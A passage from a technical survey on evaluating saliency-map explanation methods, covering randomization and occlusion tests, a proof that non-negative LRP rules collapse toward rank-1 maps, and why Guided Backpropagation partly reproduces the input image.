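When the large activations contribute positively, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is the tail of this distribution above 1:

$$P(C_S \ge C_L \mid C_L > 0) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\gamma .$$

For sets of equal size and $K = 10$, $\gamma$ is at most 0.1 and the probability at most 3.2%. With a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, the bound on the probability rises to 25%. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them fairly low, partly because many of the activations are exactly zero.

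They conclude that regions with large activations in the last unrandomized layer will usually dominate the map, whatever the weights in the layers above. The theorem covers only a single neuron, and for whole networks they rely on example maps. The theorem also gives little information about signs. $C_L$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so random upper layers should often turn evidence for a class into evidence against it. A map with signed scores can show such a change region by region, but a z+ map cannot, because all its scores have the same sign. An experiment in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) also casts doubt on large activations as the cause.

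### Do the objections explain class insensitivity?

Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the explanation, and they accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether it does. But they oppose using the similarity score to choose between methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the test necessary but not sufficient.

The test can still serve as a yes-or-no check. If a map's SSIM stays close to 1 after the classification layer's weights are randomized, that counts against the map. The check needs a threshold because two maps are almost never exactly the same. For example, the cat and spaniel maps of Sixt and colleagues differed, but not visibly.

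The objections are even weaker against the class test. Binder and colleagues complain that a network with random upper layers is implausible and that nobody would use it, but explaining a second class leaves the trained network unchanged. Noise cannot explain why the maps are too similar, because it would make them differ more. The argument about irrelevant pixels does apply, because pixels that the lower layers discard are irrelevant to both classes, but it explains the similarity only in the blank areas.

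Binder and colleagues use additivity for skip connections, meaning that the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. The map for "cat rather than dog" is then the cat map minus the dog map. If one map is a multiple of the other, their difference is too, so the same pixels appear in the same proportions as the reasons for "cat", for "dog" and for preferring one to the other. This is not a plausible description of a classifier that can tell the two apart, even one with persistent activations and skip connections.

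### Signs, shared zeros and the choice of task

Some failures in the randomization test are false alarms. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to develop Integrated Gradients, examined one involving that method in *A Note About*. An early version of the randomization experiments had found that the method's maps of MNIST digits stayed highly correlated with the original maps as the network was randomized. But with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical image. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two vectors even when their other values are random and positive. The correlation is above 0.8 when the vectors share zeros in half their positions, and about 0.98 when they share zeros in 80%.

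When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, randomizing the output layer lowered the correlation to about 0.4. Most of the remaining correlation came from multiplying by the input, since multiplying the same image by unrelated random numbers gave 0.42. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they found no correlation once they kept the signs of the scores. They cautioned that the maps could still be untrustworthy, even though this experiment had not proved it. Keeping the signs also helps LRP-0, which multiplies by the input and has signed scores. It does not help the z+ rule, because all the scores within one of its maps have the same sign.

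In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication to measure its effect. On an Inception network, leaving it out nearly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the median cosine similarity between original and randomized scores was close to zero for both versions. A word's score is the sum over the many numbers that represent it, so positive and negative parts cancel and little of the input's pattern remains. A method that seems to fail the randomization test on photographs may therefore pass it on text.

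The choice of task can also make a randomization test misleading. A digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a map for a trained network should mark the digit, and a map for a random network may well mark it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that influences both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network.

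In one of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, the network had to tell whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, some images contained a rectangle or a circle beside the digit, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the added shape. In a third, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the right object in their examples, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. They concluded that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

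These examples show that the maps depend on what the network has learned, but they don't show which layers matter. Each comparison network was either completely random or, for the photographs, had not been fine-tuned, so its lower layers differed too. Guided Backpropagation could therefore pass all these tests, even though its maps did not respond to a change in the last layer in the top-down cascade.

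### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest excluding from the test any pixels the model does not respond to and any relevance that passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that these exclusions would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would lose its generality.

Hedström and colleagues instead replace the similarity score with a measure of disorder. They sort a map's scores into 100 bins and compute the entropy of the histogram, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map after randomizing the whole network, the result is

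$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

A positive value means that the map has become more disordered, which is expected if the network's output has also become more disordered. Comparing each map with its own initial entropy removes the advantage of noisy methods. The ranking changed considerably, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient. But a histogram does not record where the scores are. If all the relevance moved from a cat to a dog and the values stayed the same, the result would be zero even though the map had changed completely.

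Hedström and colleagues also tried randomizing the layers from the input upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. Accuracy fell to chance at the first step in either order. All the maps changed more in the bottom-up order, and the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, now looked much more sensitive. Hedström and colleagues prefer this order because it disrupts the network's activations more thoroughly. But it is the wrong order for detecting whether a map depends on the upper layers, because random lower layers change the activations throughout the network, and a z+ map will change with them even if the upper weights have no effect on its shape. For the same reason, their finding that all the tested methods pass the yes-or-no check does not show that the maps depend on the upper layers.

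They compared the tests using a reliability score from 0 to 1, which is higher when a test stays stable under small disturbances and reacts to large ones. One of the two new versions came first in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, often by less than a standard deviation. The winning scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, so none of the versions is very reliable by this standard.

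Newer work has not settled on a single version of the randomization test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, lists full, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up versions. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and instead uses the rank correlation of absolute scores and a comparison of edge directions. This does not solve the problem, because noise also lowers rank correlation and absolute values hide changes of sign. Zimmermann and Loho keep SSIM as a complementary check. They randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16, which directly tests dependence on the upper layers, and report values of about 0.45 to 0.56.

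*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result of a randomization test can depend heavily on the similarity measure. After randomization, the built-in explanation map of a vision transformer for medical images still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original map. But the rank correlation of the image patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative scores almost always have a high cosine similarity. For example, the two-pixel maps (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the pixels in opposite order. SSIM is less prone to this error because its covariance term subtracts the local mean, so this error is unlikely to explain the near-perfect scores of the z+ rule.

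Comparing the maps with the input is also useful. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) correlates a trained weather model's map with a randomized model's map, and then correlates each map with the input. If both maps resemble the input, that may be why they resemble each other.

### Weaknesses of occlusion tests

Occlusion tests have the advantage of examining the trained model that people will use. But Binder and colleagues concede that covering parts of an image makes it partly implausible, and that the result depends on what replaces them. They blur patches, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. Blurring clear sky hardly alters it, so the output will hardly change even if the model relies on the blue. The test therefore favours maps that mark edges and textures, whether or not those maps depend on the upper layers.

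Zheng and colleagues add that masking creates artifacts and that the results depend heavily on the amount of masking. They suggest that Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule do well because the pixels with high scores feed many active neurons, so removing them disrupts the prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks tests of this kind down into three choices that researchers have to make: which altered inputs to compare, how to assess the model's responses, and how to combine the results. There is therefore no single occlusion ranking to judge the randomization test against.

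More basically, the usual occlusion test tracks the score of only one class. In a photograph with a single object, covering the object will lower the predicted class's score, so a method that marks the object for every class can do very well. A map can therefore mark important pixels without depending on how the upper layers use them, so a method can do well under occlusion even if its maps barely change under randomization. *qZACH-ViT* treats good occlusion results with caution in such cases for this reason. Detecting class insensitivity by occlusion would require images with at least two objects, and a check that covering the regions marked for one class lowers that class's score more than the other's.

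## Why non-negative rules collapse to a single direction

When two classes get nearly the same map, the backward pass must have lost the difference between them. Sixt and colleagues traced this loss to the z+ rule's propagation matrices, which contain no negative numbers. A long product of such matrices sends almost every starting vector in the same direction.

### Each layer averages the maps below it

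In a network with $n$ layers, the relevance of the input is

$$R^{(0)} = P_1 P_2 \cdots P_n R^{(n)},$$

where $P_l$ is the propagation matrix of layer $l$ and $R^{(n)}$ is the relevance at the output. Let $C_l = P_1 \cdots P_l$ be the product of the lowest $l$ matrices. Each column of $C_l$ is a map in its own right: column $k$ is the map that results if neuron $k$ of layer $l$ holds one unit of relevance and the other neurons of that layer hold none. If all the columns are the same, it makes no difference to the map which neurons of layer $l$ hold the relevance.

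Adding a layer on top multiplies the product $C_l$ on the right by $P_{l+1}$, so $C_{l+1} = C_l P_{l+1}$. Each column of $C_{l+1}$ is therefore a combination of the columns of $C_l$, with weights given by the corresponding column of $P_{l+1}$. Under the z+ rule these weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so each new column is a weighted average of the old ones.

With three input features, every non-negative map with a total of 1 corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the columns of $C_l$ mark out a region of that triangle. The next layer's columns are averages of these columns, so they mark out a region inside the first, and each later region lies inside the one before it. Sixt and colleagues draw the columns as arrows that span a cone, which narrows with every multiplication.

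### An example with two neurons

Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same propagation matrix,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first upper neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron, and the second sends 40% there. The columns of $A^k$ are the maps for the two possible starting points after $k$ layers:

| Layers | Start at the first neuron | Start at the second neuron | Difference in each entry |
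|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

The difference shrinks so regularly because $A$ maps the vector (1, −1) to (0.3, −0.3). After $k$ layers, the two columns differ by exactly $0.3^k$ times (1, −1). For a general starting vector $(p, q)$,

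$$A^k \begin{pmatrix} p \\ q \end{pmatrix} = (p+q)\begin{pmatrix} 4/7 \\ 3/7 \end{pmatrix} + 0.3^k\,\frac{3p-4q}{7}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the second term depends on how the relevance was divided at the top, and it disappears. The first term depends only on the total $p + q$, which affects at most the sign of the rescaled map. The exception is a starting vector with a total of exactly zero, such as (1, −1), which leaves only the second term. The z+ rule never starts from such a vector, because it explains one logit at a time.

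To undo the mixing, one has to multiply by the inverse,

$$A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4/3 \\ -1 & 7/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A^{-1}$ also sum to 1, so it conserves relevance too. The z+ rule cannot produce this matrix because it has negative entries, but LRP-0 can. For example, if the lower neurons have activations 2 and 1, and the upper neurons have weights (1, −1) and (−2, 7), the upper neurons output 1 and 3. Dividing each contribution by these totals gives the columns (2, −1) and (−4/3, 7/3). A layer with this matrix above a layer with matrix $A$ would compensate for the difference that $A$ removes, since $A A^{-1}$ is the identity.

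### Proof for the z+ rule

The same contraction occurs when the layers differ. Take two non-negative relevance vectors $r$ and $s$ at the top of a layer, each rescaled to sum to 1. They might come from two classes, or from trained and randomized upper layers. Let $\|\cdot\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

The entries of $r - s$ add up to zero, so its positive and negative parts have the same total, $t$, and $\|r-s\|_1 = 2t$. The layer turns the positive part into $t$ times a weighted average of the columns $p_k$ of $P$, and the negative part into $t$ times another such average. Two averages of the columns can't be further apart than the two most distant columns. Hence

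$$\|Pr - Ps\|_1 \;\le\; t \max_{k,l}\|p_k - p_l\|_1 \;=\; \tau(P)\,\|r-s\|_1, \qquad \tau(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{k,l} \sum_j |P_{jk} - P_{jl}| .$$

The coefficient $\tau(P)$ also equals 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two columns. The overlap of two columns is the sum, over all rows, of the smaller of their two entries. In the example, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so $\tau(A) = 0.3$, which is the exact rate in the table. The coefficient is 0 if all columns are the same, and it reaches 1 only if two upper neurons send relevance to entirely different lower neurons.

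Applying the inequality to the lowest $L$ layers in turn gives

$$\|C_L r - C_L s\|_1 \;\le\; \tau(P_1)\,\tau(P_2)\cdots\tau(P_L)\,\|r-s\|_1 .$$

The right-hand side is at most twice the product of the coefficients. With ten layers and $\tau = 0.5$ in each, any two maps would differ by at most 0.002, out of a total relevance of 1. If the coefficients stay below a fixed number smaller than 1, the difference shrinks exponentially to zero as layers are added. All columns of the matrix product then approach the same vector $c$, so the matrix product approaches the rank-1 matrix $c\,\mathbf{1}^\top$.

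The inequality places no condition on the layers above layer $L$. Randomizing them changes $r$ but not the matrices $P_1, \dots, P_L$, which depend only on the lower weights and activations. Under the z+ rule, the lower layers therefore determine the shape of the map, up to the bound, even when the upper layers are essential to the prediction.

$\tau$ is Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient, which has been used before to explain a similar loss of information in machine learning. In *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*, Bengio and Frasconi studied hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence through a hidden state that changes at random from step to step. The training algorithm sends credit for the outcome backwards through matrices of transition probabilities. Bengio and Frasconi proved that the product of these matrices approaches rank 1, so the algorithm can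 no longer determine which early state deserves the credit. In their simulations with eight states, products of fully connected random matrices had almost identical rows after only four steps. Sparser matrices took longer, and matrices that moved the state around a fixed cycle kept part of the information indefinitely.

### The theorem and its conditions

Sixt and colleagues state a more general theorem, in which the columns need not sum to 1. They consider an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of bounded size whose entries approach a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, they conclude that the product converges to a rank-1 matrix $c\,\gamma^\top$. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal, or have zero overlap, when no row has a positive entry in both.

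Their proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. By the triangle inequality, multiplying by another matrix never decreases the cosine of this angle. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, this one converges. If the limit were below 1, each further matrix would multiply the cosine by a factor above 1, and the cosine would eventually exceed 1 unless the factor approached 1. They trace that exception to zero and orthogonal columns, which they have excluded, so the limit must be 1.

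The conditions as stated are slightly too weak. If every matrix in the sequence has columns (1, 0) and (1, 2), no column is zero and the two are not orthogonal. But in the powers of this matrix, the first column stays at (1, 0) while the second approaches the direction (1, 1), so the angle between them never falls below 45 degrees. The proof rescales all the columns to length 1 before combining them, which discards the lengths that determine each column's weight in the combination. Its closing lines also exclude columns with a single non-zero entry, which rules out this example but not larger ones built in the same way. The z+ rule avoids the problem because the columns of its matrices always sum to 1, so none can outgrow the others. The proof with $\tau$ uses this property.

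The mathematics is much older than LRP. Sixt and colleagues cite John Hajnal, who proved a similar result for square matrices in 1976, and Shmuel Friedland's *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006). They extend Friedland's result to rectangular matrices by multiplying the matrices of neighbouring layers until each product is square. *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (online 2008) gives a version of Hajnal's result with a convergence rate. If, for some number $g$, any product of $g$ of the matrices has only positive entries, the distance between two vectors decays at least exponentially.

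A more recent proof gives an explicit bound for finite products. Kritchevski (2025), in *Alignment in products of positive matrices and Birkhoff's contraction formula*, measures the misalignment of a positive matrix by comparing two rows and two columns at a time. These meet in four entries, and the product of the two entries on one diagonal, divided by the product of the other two, is 1 if the columns are proportional there. If $R$ is the largest such ratio anywhere in the matrix, its coefficient is

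$$\tau_B = 1 - \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{R}} .$$

Kritchevski shows with elementary algebra that $\tau_B(AB) \le \tau_B(A)\,\tau_B(B)$. The inequality holds for rectangular matrices, whatever their column sums. For the example, $R = 0.42/0.12 = 3.5$ and $\tau_B \approx 0.303$, close to the true rate of 0.3. But the formula requires every entry to be positive, and a z+ matrix has a zero wherever a contribution is negative. The formula therefore applies only to groups of layers whose combined matrix has no zeros, much like Hajnal's condition.

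### Do real networks meet the conditions?

The requirement that a limit exists doesn't apply to a network with 16 layers, which has only finitely many matrices. It is also unnecessary, because the rows of a product can become equal even if the product never converges, as Bengio and Frasconi point out. For products that grow in the order used here, *Asymptotic Consensus Without Self-Confidence* (2013) proves that a product converges to rank 1 if and only if its Dobrushin coefficient goes to zero. A finite network can only come close to rank 1, and how close depends on the coefficients of its layers.

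Zero columns are rarely a problem. An active neuron without a bias has at least one positive contribution, so its column has a positive entry. The columns of inactive neurons don't matter, since these neurons hold no relevance.

Whether two columns can be orthogonal depends on the type of layer. In a dense layer, every upper neuron connects to all the lower ones, and two columns are orthogonal only if their upper neurons share no positive contributor. If the signs of the weights were independent coin flips, two neurons above 100 active ones would have about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of sharing none. Sixt and colleagues conclude that dense layers satisfy the condition of having no orthogonal columns.

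A 1×1 convolution does not satisfy it, because it computes each position in the image from the same position in the layer below. Columns that belong to different positions never overlap. Suppose that there are two positions and that the matrix $A$ acts separately at each. After many layers, the relevance is

$$\big((p+q)\,(4/7,\,3/7),\;\; (u+v)\,(4/7,\,3/7)\big),$$

where $p, q$ and $u, v$ are the amounts that the two positions held at the top. The upper layers can still shift relevance from one position to the other, but they can't change how it divides within a position. The product approaches rank 2 here, and in general its rank approaches the number of positions that do not mix.

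Convolutions with larger filters mix neighbouring positions, but only gradually. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Opposite corners are six steps apart in each direction, and a 3 × 3 filter reaches one step, so after three such layers the areas that receive relevance from the two corners meet in the middle. The collapse depends on whether columns overlap after several layers, which can happen even if each layer's matrix has some orthogonal columns. Work on networks of agents that average their values uses the same idea. *Consensus over Random Graph Processes* (2011) calls a matrix scrambling if no two rows are orthogonal (its rows correspond to the columns here) and gives conditions under which a product of matrices becomes scrambling.

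Shortcut connections in a ResNet slow the collapse because part of the relevance skips the mixing. If half of the relevance takes the shortcut and half goes through $A$, the matrix is $\tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A$, and each layer multiplies the difference between the two starting points by 0.65 instead of 0.3. After five layers 12% of the difference remains, and after 16 layers 0.1%, so ResNet-50 is still deep enough to lose nearly all of it.

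### Why a few wide layers are enough

The bound with $\tau$ is a worst case, and the collapse is usually much faster. Consider a layer with $m$ lower and $M$ upper neurons, and suppose for simplicity that the entries of its propagation matrix vary independently around their mean of $1/m$ with a standard deviation of $\rho/m$. If the relevance of the upper neurons deviates from an even spread by a fraction $\delta$ on average, its effect on a lower neuron is an average of $M$ unrelated terms. Such terms mostly cancel, and the part of the lower relevance that depends on the deviation shrinks to a fraction of about

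$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{M}}\,\delta .$$

For the z+ rule with normally distributed weights and equal activations, $\rho = \sqrt{\pi - 1} \approx 1.46$. A layer with 1,000 upper neurons therefore reduces the differences to about a twentieth, and two such layers reduce them to about a 500th. These figures are only rough because trained weights are not independent, but they explain why even a shallow network can show the problem.

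The estimate also accounts for some rules with negative entries. With α = 2 and β = 1, LRP-αβ has $\rho \approx 3.8$, which is small compared with $\sqrt{M}$ in a wide layer, so the negative entries slow the collapse but don't prevent it. For LRP-0, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the denominator, so $\rho$ is around $\sqrt{m}$ or larger. In layers of equal width the factor is then about 1 or more, and the differences remain.

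Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence speed with random matrices that had the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating each 3×3 filter as a 1×1 filter. Products of matrices with positive entries converged exponentially, and setting half of the entries to zero slowed this only slightly. After seven multiplications, the product's columns were aligned up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The columns also aligned when the matrices had some negative entries, as long as the negative entries had a small enough weight.

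### Measuring the collapse in trained networks

To see whether this happens in practice, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They choose a layer, replace its relevance by two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ of random numbers from a normal distribution, and propagate both down through the trained network with the method under test. At every layer on the way, they compute the cosine similarity of the results,

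$$\frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two propagated vectors. If the product of the matrices has rank 1, both vectors end up as multiples of the same vector $c$. Strictly speaking, the similarity is then either 1 or −1, because the two multiples can have opposite signs, so its absolute value is what matters.

CSC needs only ordinary backward passes, whereas computing the singular values of the whole product would involve an enormous matrix for a large image network. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in perpendicular directions, and a product close to rank 1 has one singular value much larger than all the others.

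The experiments used five random vectors for each of 200 images, giving 1,000 paths. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the median similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, though LRP-αβ converged more weakly on VGG-16 at the unusually high setting α = 5, β = 4. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. Even in the small six-layer network for CIFAR-10, the z+ rule reached a median above $1 - 10^{-6}$.

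Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are strongly aligned, but they are about 8 degrees apart and differ by a vector of length 0.14. This leaves some room for the upper layers to influence the map. At $1 - 10^{-6}$, the threshold for the six-layer network, the difference has a length of 0.0014, which is too small to see in a picture and leaves the upper layers almost no room to influence the map.

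The random vectors are a harder test for the z+ rule than normal use is, because their positive and negative entries largely cancel when summed, and this sum determines the strength of the common direction. In normal use, relevance starts from a single class and has only one sign under the z+ rule, so nothing cancels and the maps should align even more closely.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compute the similarity for CSC separately at each position of the image. CSC therefore measures whether the upper layers can change how relevance divides among the channels at a position, but not whether they can move relevance between positions, as they can in a stack of 1×1 convolutions. This means CSC can be high even when the map's coarse distribution changes. The class and randomization tests rule this out for the plain z+ rule, because the whole maps barely changed in those tests.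 At the pixels, the similarity is also high partly by chance, because each position has only three colour channels and two random vectors in three dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.5.

Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution also reached 0.99, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because their backward pass is not a plain product of matrices.

### Signed matrices can collapse too

The theorem makes non-negativity a sufficient condition for collapse. It is not a necessary one, as the inverse matrix from the example shows. A single multiplication by $A^{-1}$ undoes one multiplication by $A$, but repeated multiplication by $A^{-1}$ produces a collapse of its own:

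$$A^{-5} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 176.9 & -234.6 \\ -175.9 & 235.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column still sums to 1, but both columns now lie almost exactly along the line through (1, −1). After rescaling, the two starting points give the same map with opposite signs.

Long products of random matrices typically behave this way. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015) describes how, when the size of the matrices is fixed and their number grows, each singular value of the product grows or decays exponentially at its own rate. If the rates differ, the largest singular value eventually becomes much larger than the rest, and the product is close to rank 1 after rescaling. Products of rotations, for example, are an exception because they preserve the angles between vectors.

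The gradient is a product of signed matrices, which could in principle also converge to rank 1. Sixt and colleagues write that it does not, and their measurements support this for the networks they tested. Whether the claim holds in general as networks get deeper depends on the width of their layers.

Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, worked out this dependence for products of $N$ random $n \times n$ matrices with independent normal entries. The growth rates of the two largest singular values differ by only about $1/n$ per factor. Once $N$ is much larger than $n \log n$, the ratio between the two is, with high probability, at least

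$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} \ge e^{cN/n},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The number of layers must therefore be much larger than their width before one direction dominates. A network with 16 layers and 1,000 neurons per layer has $N/n = 0.016$, which is nowhere near that range. Width has the opposite effect under the z+ rule, where a wider layer averages over more columns and speeds up the collapse.

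*Lyapunov exponents for products of truncated orthogonal matrices* (2025) also stresses the ratio of matrix size to the number of factors, and connects these singular values to how gradients grow or shrink across layers. But the weights of a trained network are not independent random numbers, and its ReLU masks depend on the weights. The random-matrix results give good reason to expect that the gradient doesn't collapse in ordinary image networks, but they don't prove this for any particular network.

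Training can also reduce the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of the derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that, in the limit of infinite depth, a function's representation cost, which measures how large the weights must be to produce it, is at least proportional to the highest rank its Jacobian reaches. A very deep network trained to keep its weights small would therefore tend towards functions whose gradients span only a few directions.

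Such a low rank would not be a fault of the explanation method. If the gradients for "cat" and "dog" point in the same direction, a small change to the image that doesn't affect one logit, to first order, doesn't affect the other either. Both logits respond to the same combination of pixels, and the gradients correctly show this. The z+ rule, however, gives nearly the same map for both classes even when their gradients differ.

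## A second account in which the map reproduces the input

The rank-1 theorem explains why a z+ map hardly depends on the upper layers, but it does not cover Guided Backpropagation or predict what the surviving direction looks like. An older paper, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018), fills part of this gap. It argues that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution partly recover the input image, whichever class they are supposed to explain.

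### Recovering an image from random weights

Nie and colleagues begin with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a dense layer that outputs the logits. All its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

Take one patch $y$ of the image, written as a vector. Filter $i$ has the weight vector $w_i$ and is active if $w_i \cdot y > 0$. Let $v_i$ be the weight that connects its output at this patch to the logit. The two methods then assign to the patch

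$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i \text{ active}} v_i\, w_i, \qquad \text{Guided Backpropagation: } \sum_{i \text{ active}} [v_i]^+ w_i .$$

The weight vector of an active filter makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with $y$. Across many active filters, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to $y$ point in random directions and cancel, while the parts along $y$ are all positive and add up. The gradient loses this effect because $v_i$ is negative as often as positive, so half the vectors are flipped and the sum is mostly noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative $v_i$, and the expected contribution per filter is

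$$\mathbb{E}\big[[v]^+\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}_{w\cdot y>0}\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|} = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|} .$$

The class does not appear in this expression. Adding up the overlapping patches gives back the image if $N$ is large and all patches have about the same length $\|y\|$. In real photographs, patch lengths vary. Each patch enters the sum with length 1, so a dim patch counts as much as a bright one, and the recovered image should have more even local contrast than the original.

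Without max-pooling, Deconvolution produces noise because it sums over all filters, whether or not their neurons were active, and the filters' weight vectors average to zero. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest activation in each window, so the backward signal mostly returns to active neurons and Deconvolution behaves more like Guided Backpropagation. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with a random network, Deconvolution produced noise without pooling and a recognizable cat with it. Pooling occasionally selects an inactive neuron or passes over an active one, which they think may cause the texture-like artifacts in Deconvolution maps.

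### Eight weight vectors on a circle

A two-dimensional example makes the geometry visible. Let the input be $x = (1, 0)$, and let eight hidden neurons have weight vectors of length 1, spread evenly around a circle at 22.5, 67.5, 112.5 degrees and so on. Four of them are active. Suppose that the weights from these four to two classes, A and B, have opposite signs:

| Direction of weight vector | Activation | Weight to class A | Weight to class B |
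|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 1 | −1 |
| −22.5° | 0.92 | −1 | 1 |
| 67.5° | 0.38 | −1 | 1 |
| −67.5° | 0.38 | 1 | −1 |

The gradient is (0, −1.08) for class A and (0, 1.08) for class B. These point in opposite directions, and both are perpendicular to the input. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the two vectors with positive weights and gives (1.31, −0.54) for A and (1.31, 0.54) for B. Both of these maps lie within 22.5 degrees of the input.

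The usual measure of this likeness is input alignment, the cosine similarity between a map $R$ and the input:

$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|} .$$

It is 0.92 for both Guided Backpropagation maps and 0 for both gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, $\langle \nabla f, x\rangle = f(x)$, so a gradient aligns with the input only if the logit is large compared with $\|\nabla f\|\,\|x\|$. In the example both logits are zero.

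With eight vectors the two classes still get visibly different maps, 45 degrees apart. More vectors bring both maps closer to the input, and the number needed grows with the number of inputs per neuron. For a dense random layer with $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the averages above give an alignment of roughly

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi^2 d/N}} .$$

A patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, so 1,000 filters give about 0.89. A whole ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so a dense layer with 4,096 neurons gives only 0.05. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation on a dense network of this size gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and the picture reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the result was worse than with 64 convolutional filters. The small filters of image networks are thus part of why these maps look so crisp.

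### What training changes

Guided Backpropagation reproduces the fine detail of the whole image in a random VGG-16, but loses much of the background in a trained one. Nie and colleagues attribute this loss to "dead zones". Trained filters no longer point evenly in all directions, so some patches activate none of them and receive no signal in the backward pass. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, which removes the uniform areas, and later convolutions remove further patterns, leaving a partial copy of the image.

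This explains how the maps look, but explaining why they are insensitive to class takes a further step, because the random-weight theorem no longer applies. Nie and colleagues compared the weights of two randomly chosen neurons in the first dense layer of VGG-16 and found nearly identical histograms. They inferred that any two neurons in this layer send back almost the same map, so it doesn't matter how the class weights combine them. The inference is weak, because two neurons can have identical histograms even when their large weights are on entirely different inputs.

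Their experiments are better evidence. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they measured the distance between the maps of two randomly chosen classes. In both a trained and a random VGG-16, this distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or Deconvolution. They also loaded trained weights from the bottom up and left the rest of the network random. Guided Backpropagation removed more of the background as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Once the trained part reached the last convolutional block, it made almost no difference whether the dense layers were trained or random.

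The effect of randomizing a single layer of the trained network depended on the layer's position. Randomizing the first convolution made the map blurry. Randomizing one in the middle gave a sharp map with a lot of background, while randomizing one in the last block left the map sharp and free of background. The learned weights therefore do shape these maps, but mostly by determining what the lower layers let through.

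### Extending the theory to the z+ rule

Nie and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the z+ rule, although the rule's maps look much like those of Guided Backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues thought that methods with similar maps should have a common explanation, and they proposed one for Guided Backpropagation, the z+ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition and RectGrad. RectGrad passes a signal back through a neuron only if the product of the neuron's activation and the signal exceeds a threshold.

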